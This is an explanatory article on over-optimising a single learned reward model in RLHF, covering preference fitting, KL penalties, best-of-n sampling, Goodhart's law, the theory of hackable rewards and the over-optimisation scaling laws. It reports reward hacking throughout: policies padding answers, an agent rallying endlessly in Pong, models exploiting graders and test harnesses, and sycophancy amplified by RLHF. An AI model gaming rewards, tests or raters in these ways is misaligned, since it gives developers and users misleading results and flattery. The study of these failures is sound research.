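# Over-optimising a single reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback

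## How a reward model is fitted and then optimised

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to behave as people prefer when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. People compare samples of the system's behaviour and record which they like better. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those records so that it can score any piece of behaviour. They then train the original system to score highly. This system is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. RLHF is now a standard stage in turning large language models into chatbots.

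The reward model's score is an estimate of what people want, fitted to a limited number of comparisons. A policy that trains against it for long enough may learn behaviour that scores very well but that the people who made the comparisons would hate. Researchers disagree about how bad this can get and what to do about it, and much of the disagreement depends on how the fitting and the training work.

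Other researchers had trained agents from human ratings and rankings for years before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. People compared pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the language model GPT-2. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it for summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to train InstructGPT to follow instructions more generally. Labellers preferred the answers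 of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, and this result helps explain why the method spread.

### From comparisons to scores

People are bad at giving responses consistent marks out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues noticed this in early experiments and asked people to choose between responses instead, as nearly everyone has done since. Each record of preference data contains a prompt, two responses and the choice between them. In a real example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The record doesn't include a reason, and the correct name, the cautious advice or the length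 of the answer could each explain the choice.

To turn choices into scores, most of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₂ to y₁ is then the logistic function of the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1))}}$$

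Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points gives the chance that one player beats the other. If two answers score 2 and 1, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. Training minimises the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the choice the person made. When the two answers' scores differ by 1, −log P is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if they chose the other. The network is usually a copy of a language model, with the layer that predicts the next word replaced by one that outputs a single number.

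If a hundred people compared the same two answers and 73 chose the first, the best-fitting gap between their scores would be ln(73/27), almost exactly 1. Such repeated comparisons are rare, and Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to more than one labeller. When a pair has a single vote, widening the gap always increases the likelihood. The scores are held down because the same parameters have to fit thousands of other pairs and because training stops early (after one pass through the data, in Ziegler and colleagues' case). Christiano and colleagues also built in a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the choice is obvious.

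The formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons can't fix their overall level. Adding 100 to every score for a given prompt changes none of the predictions. This is harmless, because Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions which differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal policy in the next step. Comparisons also don't fix the scores of responses unlike any that people compared, and this does matter for over-optimisation.

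A reward model predicts human preferences fairly well on responses like those in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

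### Training the policy on the score

In the second step, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. All three of the language-model projects above used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The method is affordable because no person needs to read these responses. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million responses per run with at most 60,000 human labels.

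The usual aim is not the highest score outright. Developers maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the base policy (the model as it stood before this step began) and β is a weight that the developers choose. The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the responses that π now gives, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy identical to the base policy is at 0 nats. A policy that gave only responses from the base policy's rarest thousandth, in their old proportions, would be at ln 1000, about 6.9 nats.

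Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps responses close to those used to fit the reward model. In the style experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vivid. There the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic, by keeping the policy close to the base policy.

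This objective has an exact solution, which all the later theory uses:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of each response is its base probability times exp(reward/β), divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one. For example, a prompt might have only three possible answers: an ordinary one that the base policy gives 90% of the time, a better one it gives 9.9% of the time, and an odd one it gives 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, respectively.

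| Weight β | Ordinary answer (score 0) | Better answer (score 1) | Odd answer (score 3) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 75.7% | 22.6% | 1.7% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 44.2% | 35.9% | 19.8% | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 0.4% | 99.5% | 6.85 |
| towards 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6.91 |

At a weight of 1, the policy mostly gives better answers in place of ordinary ones. At 0.2, it gives the odd answer almost every time, and whether that is an improvement depends entirely on whether the score of 3 was right. As the weight goes to zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring response, however rare it was under the base policy, provided its base probability was not zero. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string, so in the limit the base policy affects only how probability is divided among responses tied for the highest score.

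Actual training runs stop short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best reward attainable at each divergence and found that their policy's reward was still considerably lower after two million responses, though longer training closed most of the gap. Their runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the base policy, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a target distance, such as 10 nats for happy continuations. In three runs that Stiennon and colleagues trained against one reward model, halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the final distance by five, from 3.8 to 19 nats, and a β of 0.07 gave 9.4 nats.

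### Best-of-n

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. It does this without training the policy further, and increasing n makes the optimisation stronger.

If no two responses tie, picking the highest-scoring of n responses gives a policy whose KL divergence from the base policy is log n − (n−1)/n. To derive this, let u be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than a given one. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that density is the KL divergence. It is 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512.

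For years papers quoted this formula as the exact KL divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n approaches giving the better response every time, so its KL divergence from the base policy never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true divergence when each response is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, as with long texts.

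Since the divergence grows at most with the logarithm of n, each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many draws. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested up to n = 60,000, which is about 10 nats. Matching the 19 nats of the longest run above would take nearly 500 million draws for every prompt, so nobody reaches extreme divergences with best-of-n by accident. However, the same divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain in score.

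### Proxies, over-optimisation and the naive pipeline

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, which training maximises in place of what people want. Measuring where the two diverge requires knowing what people want, but asking them about every stage of every run is too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the ground truth. It labelled pairs of responses in place of people, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. The large model's score is called the gold reward. Gold scores cost almost nothing to collect, but the large model's judgements may be easier for another network to learn than people's judgements are.

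Over-optimisation means optimising past the point where a higher proxy reward goes with a lower true or gold reward. Gao and colleagues measured how the gold reward rises and then falls. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting in his course slides, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but that reward no longer matches what users want.

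Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward in ways the designers did not want, for example by padding answers because longer ones score higher. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats reward hacking and over-optimisation as synonyms, as do many others. The distinction is useful because a policy can pad its answers a little and still be improving overall. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's own version was about statistical regularities that collapse when people use them for control.

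A naive pipeline fits one reward function, freezes it, treats its scores as the truth and optimises hard against them. The people who developed RLHF mostly did something more careful. Christiano and colleagues averaged the scores of several reward models and kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained. When they used only early comparisons, one agent learned to play endless rallies of Pong without trying to score. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues refitted the reward model 19 times during a run. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues froze the reward model during each run, but they penalised KL divergence and included responses from already optimised policies in later rounds of comparisons. Gao and colleagues deliberately ran something very close to the fully naive pipeline as an experiment, with one frozen proxy reward model and, in most of their reinforcement learning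 runs, a KL weight of zero.

Learned reward models are still widely used. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still describe the two steps as the standard framework, with one-step methods as the main alternative. The best known one-step method is direct preference optimisation, in which Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward of a response equals β log(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant cancels out when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so developers can fit the policy directly to the preference data. The policy still defines a reward function implicitly. Aouad and colleagues write that post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text, typically involves learning a proxy reward explicitly or implicitly, and they call a cap on divergence the consensus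 recipe.

Alongside learned scores, developers now use rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. According to Lambert, the training for OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o included a reward model fitted to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and this signal overpowered the primary rewards during reinforcement learning. A program's check is also a proxy, and Lambert describes models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task. But a programmer can read and repair the rule behind a faulty check, whereas a learned score has no such rule to inspect. In cases the preference data don't cover, the score depends on how the network happened to generalise.

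## The case that optimising one fitted reward leads to extremes

That dependence would hardly matter if the trained policy kept giving responses like the ones people had compared. Optimisation pushes it away from them. The argument that this ends badly has five steps:

1. A finite set of comparisons leaves many consistent reward functions, meaning functions that predict the recorded choices equally well.
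2. Fitting returns one of them.
3. Consistent reward functions agree about responses close to the recorded ones and can disagree widely about the rest.
4. A strong optimiser finds the responses that the chosen function scores highest, and these are often far from anything in the data.
5. Nothing in the data makes those responses good under the other consistent functions, and any of the others might be the one that matches what people want.

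### An example with accuracy and reassurance

Suppose only two properties of a response matter, its accuracy a and how reassuring it is, s. People compared each pair of three responses, with (a, s) equal to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and always preferred the one with higher values. The reward functions r = a and r = s both fit these choices. Both put gaps of 1, 1 and 2 between the three pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the recorded choices the same probabilities under each (73%, 73% and 88%), and the likelihoods are identical. Doubling all the scores would improve both fits equally. A million more comparisons between responses with a = s would still fit both functions equally well.

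Suppose neither property can be negative and a + s can be at most 10, since an answer has limited room. A policy that maximises s gives the response (0, 10). Under r = a, this scores 0, which is lower than the worst recorded response. The response (5, 5) was also available and scores higher than every recorded response under both functions.

Any weighted average of the two properties fits the data just as well. With equal weights, every response on the line a + s = 10 ties for the highest score. With 51% of the weight on reassurance, the only optimum is (0, 10), and with 51% on accuracy it is (10, 0). *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves more generally that when several behaviours tie for best, a small added reward determines which one is optimal. The paper mostly describes beneficial uses of this, such as adding a slight length penalty so that the shorter of two chains of reasoning that reach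 the correct answer becomes optimal.

Real reward models have the same problem with more features. One built on the language model LLaMA 7B has 4,096, compared with two in the example. Liu and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey that if the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, comparisons only provide information about combinations of weights that change the score gap between the two responses in a recorded pair. In the example, accuracy and reassurance always rise together, so the data contain no information about how to trade one for the other. Identifiability theorems give the conditions under which comparisons determine the reward. Features are rarely tied together this exactly in real data, but if only a few recorded responses are accurate but not reassuring, the estimate of the trade-off depends on those few.

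Step 4, the claim that the highest scores lie far from the data, needs more defence than the others. One reason to expect this is that far more responses lie there than near the data. Another is that even if a reward model overrates responses as often as it underrates them, those at the top of its ranking will tend to be overrated, because overrating moves a response up the ranking. The errors are also likely to be largest far from the data, where no comparison has corrected them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists styles, lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the data as things a policy may discover there.

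Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and a data set with a single comparison, in which the best response beat the middle one. Direct preference optimisation then drives the probability of the middle response to zero but does not determine how the remaining probability is split between the other two. A policy that gives the worst response half the time therefore fits the data perfectly.

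### A proxy that correlates with quality

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons it hasn't seen, but a good result doesn't rule out this kind of failure. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three responses to one prompt. The base policy gives a good response (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that is strong in the bad response. The good response gets a reward of 0.62, the mediocre one 0.48 and the bad one 0.64.

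Under the base policy this is a good proxy. Its correlation with quality is 0.88, and it correctly orders two differing draws from the base policy 92% of the time. It fails only on pairs that include the bad response, which make up about one in 25 of the pairs drawn from the base policy, but the bad response has the highest reward. Gans calculates mean quality for the base policy and for the limit of hard optimisation, and the values between come from the formula for the optimal policy.

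| Weight β on the KL penalty | Share of the bad response | Mean reward | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 7.3% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| towards 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Mild optimisation helps here because it moves probability from the mediocre response to the good one. After that, the only way to gain more reward is to give the bad response more often. As the weight falls from 0.03 to 0.005, mean reward rises by 0.014 while mean quality falls by 0.306, so the reward column alone does not reveal the decline. Gans chose the numbers to make the point, so the example proves that this can happen but not that it is common.

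In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result about a policy's regret, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best available. A low enough test error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed level of error, however small, some data distributions still allow a policy that is optimal for the learned reward and has large regret. This can happen because test error is an average over the responses in the data, and the optimised policy may put most of its probability on responses that had little weight in that average. The paper also shows that similar problems remain when training includes a penalty like the one in RLHF.

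### Rewards that leave something out

So far, the argument shows only that a good result is not guaranteed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) argue in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that we should expect a bad one because the things people value compete for limited resources.

In their model, the world has several attributes and a person wants more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising at once. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on some of the attributes and omits at least one. Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimising. The response (0, 10) is an example, with accuracy as the omitted attribute.

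An attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster. If people cared only about the sum a + s, (0, 10) would be as good as (5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which it is disastrous. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to do real damage. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually makes the person worse off than at the start, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to meet the first condition, and they are common. For example, a tenth reassuring sentence adds less than the first and may displace a fact the reader needs.

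Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. In the simulation, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting level. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes the proxy contains.

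In RLHF, the learned reward model reads the whole response, so nobody has deliberately hidden accuracy from it. But if accuracy and reassurance always rose together in the data, fitting may give accuracy no weight, and the optimum is then the same as if the designers had forgotten it. The theorem also assumes a robot that optimises without limit, whereas RLHF runs stop early or use a KL penalty. Marklund and colleagues examined in 2026 what a much more capable optimiser would do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can gain from an incomplete proxy by continuing to revise it as the world changes, provided that the robot moves slowly enough and doesn't waste resources.

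A proxy can also include everything that matters and still fail badly because one weight is slightly off. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a goal that gives a large reward, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. On the way to the goal is a stepping stone that has no value in itself. If the proxy gives a twentieth of the goal's reward for each moment at the stepping stone, the agent gets more reward on average by staying there forever, so it never reaches the goal.

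### How rarely two rewards are safe to swap

A designer might still hope for a proxy that is simpler than the true reward and never rises when the true reward falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a pair of rewards unhackable. A pair is hackable if some policy scores higher than another on one reward but lower on the other.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is safe, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value twice as much.

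The safe case depends on the robot having only eight possible policies, one for each set of rooms. When policies can mix behaviours in any proportion, as language models do, almost no pair of true and proxy rewards is safe. For example, suppose a good, a middling and a bad response have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, so their order is the same under both. A policy that gives the good response 70% of the time and the bad one 30% of the time averages 0.7 on both rewards. Switching to the middling response every time raises the proxy reward to 0.9 but lowers the true reward to 0.5.

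Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if raising the expected value of one never lowers that of the other. They prove that if the set of policies includes every small variation on at least one policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them is the same for every policy. Expected reward is a sum of the rewards for individual events, weighted by how often each event happens under the policy. Two non-constant sums of this kind that never move in opposite directions must be the same apart from their scale and an added constant. The result still holds when the set is restricted to policies that come close to maximising the proxy. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse's summary for the Alignment Forum, adds that it also holds for policies sufficiently close to a given base policy, so a tight limit on divergence doesn't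 make a different reward unhackable.

With a finite list of policies, safe pairs of genuinely different rewards exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the original proof of this needed one more condition, which fails only in degenerate cases. Skalse doubts that such pairs help in practice, because they come from changing the true reward very slightly, which hardly simplifies it.

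Any two consistent reward functions that rank policies differently are therefore hackable with respect to each other. This may not matter in practice, because the definition counts even a loss of a thousandth of a point, and changes in the policy that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and in 2022 they thought that developers had usually been able to avoid hacking with some care. They recommend using reward learning to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their condition for a safe proxy too restrictive. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and defines hacking as optimisation that leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. Gans's example meets this stricter definition, with a correlation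 of 0.88 and a fall in quality from 0.743 to 0.4.

### Misread raters and misguided raters

In all these examples, the reward model could be wrong about what the raters prefer. But raters may also prefer responses that are bad for them, and then a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will lead the policy to those responses. The two faults can produce policies that look identical. Suppose a policy gives the response (0, 10), which is soothing and entirely inaccurate. Developers can identify the fault by showing raters that response next to (3, 3). If the raters choose (3, 3), the reward model predicted their preference incorrectly. If they choose (0, 10), the prediction was correct, and the problem is what the raters like or what they are able to check.

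Misreading is the only one of these problems that is ambiguity between consistent reward functions, and the only one that goes away with more comparisons of the right kind. If raters choose (3, 3) over (0, 10), their choice is evidence against r = s. If they choose (0, 10), it is evidence against r = a, even though r = a would have served them better.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) isolates the case of misguided raters by assuming that developers have enough data to know the raters' preferences exactly and can fit any reward function. Even then, if raters favour responses that affirm their own views, the learned reward favours agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how a systematic shift in the raters' state while they judge would change the probabilities of their choices, then the fitted gaps between scores, and finally the odds of each response under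 the optimised policy. Several reward models fitted to such data would all learn the same bias, so comparing them would not expose it.

The gold-reward experiments of Gao and colleagues isolate the reward model's errors in learning preferences, because the gold model's own preferences are correct by definition. In systems trained on people's choices, these errors can combine with flaws in the preferences themselves. When comparing ordinary answers, raters may slightly favour those that agree with them, and the reward model may extrapolate this to a level of flattery that the same raters would find repellent.

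### Do real reward models generalise sensibly?

The main objection is that it does not matter that countless reward functions are consistent with a data set. One such function gives a score of a million to every response containing the word "teapot", provided that no recorded response does, but nobody expects training to produce that function. Reward models start out as language models that have already learned a great deal about how people write and what they praise, and this may lead them all to generalise from the comparisons in roughly the way a person would. If so, we can infer little about the few functions that training finds from the spread among all mathematically possible ones, and the danger described in steps 3 and 5 is mostly theoretical.

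There is some evidence that optimising hard against one fitted reward can still produce ordinary answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token (a word or a fragment of one) in each model's vocabulary. The larger vocabulary had about 256,000 tokens, including bits of computer code and stray punctuation. Because the search covered every possible one-token answer, the argument suggests that something bizarre should have scored highest. In the smallest model, the highest-scoring tokens were variants of "love", "wonder", "hope", "joy" and "bliss".

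The same experiment also gives the other side some support. The ten models differed substantially in their rankings, even when they came from the same developer. They tended to overvalue common tokens and gave low scores to references to some groups of people. The smallest model's lowest-scoring tokens included slurs and words for violent crimes, as one would hope, but also "pathologist". One-token answers are also an easy test, because the space of ten-token answers, about 10⁵⁴ of them, leaves far more room for unintended high scores. Since the models did not all share the same training data and starting network, their disagreements can't be attributed to ambiguity in a single set of comparisons.

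Testing the objection properly requires reward models that are fitted to the same preference data and differ only in ways unrelated to what people want, such as the random seed. These models need to score responses from a policy trained hard against one of them, at several strengths of optimisation, because reward functions that fit the data can agree on held-out comparisons and still differ elsewhere. If the other models score those responses just as highly, all the models generalise in similar ways. People then have to judge the same responses, because reward models built from similar language models could all overrate the same bad answer.

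## The case for one reward model and limited optimisation

The argument against a single fitted reward applies only when optimisation is strong. A developer who accepts it can still use one reward model by stopping the optimisation while the policy's responses resemble the ones people compared. In Gans's example, mild optimisation improved the responses, and quality fell below its starting level only once the KL penalty had become very weak.

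Limited optimisation should be fairly safe because it limits how much the reward model's average error can grow. Suppose a reward model's scores have an average absolute error of 0.1 on the base policy's responses. If the trained policy gives no response more than four times as often as the base policy does, the average error on its responses is at most 0.4, because at worst it gives every badly scored response four times as often. Best-of-4 sampling meets this condition, since drawing four responses makes any given response at most four times as likely to be chosen. For best-of-1,000, the limit is 100, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

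Limiting the optimisation also takes little extra work. The KL penalty is already part of the usual objective, and early stopping only requires developers to save copies of the policy as it trains. According to Lambert's 2025 textbook on RLHF, researchers have proposed many other ways to restrain the policy, but most fall out of use with the next generation of models while the KL penalty remains. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the aim as moving the policy enough to improve its behaviour, but not so far that it leaves the region where the reward model is reliable. Whether this works depends on where that region ends and on whether KL divergence is a good measure of the distance to its edge.

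### Where the gold reward peaks

Later work on over-optimisation builds on a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. They used a reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT as the gold standard. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and they kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models on the rest and then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. Under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

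Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. These curves fit the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises initially, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives the following values.

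| d | KL divergence (nats) | Draws per prompt (n) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

Six draws already give three-quarters of the best possible gain. The best-of-n curve is also flat near its top. Any divergence between about 2.3 and 6.3 nats gives at least 93% of the peak gain, so a developer doesn't need to find the peak exactly. Reinforcement learning leaves even more room for error, because its gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the reinforcement learning gain peaks at 7.4 nats and returns to zero at 55.

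Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small divergences.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimisation, and the improvement was smooth enough to predict. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Training a proxy on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement. The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that developers could find the peak on a small policy and use the same KL divergence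 for a larger one, although two sizes are limited evidence.

One of the paper's examples shows how rough the gold reward is as a stand-in for human judgment. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among n = 10 samples was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The paper's curves average over many prompts, which removes much of this noise but not any consistent difference between the gold scores and human preferences.

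When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to these runs, the policy settled at a smaller divergence. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but left the gold reward unchanged, so it had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Training without a separate reward model leads to the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human ones, and the models' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under weak KL limits, the models often peaked a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. Gao and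 colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d. The smallest model over-optimised most. Because the policy also serves as the reward model in these methods, this agrees with the earlier finding that small proxies tolerate less optimisation.

### How far the preference data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues derived one from a deliberately simple model, close to the one in which Marklund and colleagues study limits on an agent's capability. There is a large stock of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a candidate answer with probability p. People compare M pairs, which someone chose without knowing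 the rewards. If K is the largest KL divergence allowed, then no policy can beat the base policy's average reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part of the bound with K comes from the shape of the normal distribution. The base policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so it gets an ordinary draw. A policy that does much better has to put probability on draws that are rare for the base policy, and the tail of a normal distribution thins out so fast that this is expensive in KL divergence. In detail, a standard inequality gives, for every positive t,

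$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The part of the bound that depends on M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others, so the expected reward of the others stays at the average. At best, a policy can pick the highest-reward response among the compared ones that suit the prompt, and there are on average at most 2pM of those. The largest of m normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which gives the bound.

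Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, more data raises it only slightly. With p = 1, the gain is at most 5.2σ for 300,000 comparisons and 5.6σ for 3 million. Doubling the 5.2σ limit would take about 10²³ comparisons. The corresponding advice is to let the KL budget grow like log(pM). At p = 1, that is about 13.3 nats for 300,000 comparisons and 15.6 nats for 3 million, and further divergence can't raise the bound. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the bound. If people compare every pair among √(2M) responses, choosing the highest-ranked suitable response gets within a factor of √2 of the bound when the budgets are large. This also holds when label noise follows the Bradley–Terry model.

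A ceiling doesn't explain why the gold reward falls. In the construction that nearly reaches the bound, the proxy score is the expected true reward given the data, so responses that were never compared get an average score. The mean proxy reward then equals the mean true reward for every policy, and excess optimisation is wasted but harmless. Real reward models often give high scores to responses about which the data contain no information. They also generalise from one response to another, which is why they are trained. In the theoretical model, a comparison gives no information about other responses except through p, a rough allowance for overlap between prompts.

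To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. Then they scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest mean gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80% for a fit in √M and 57% for a fit in M.

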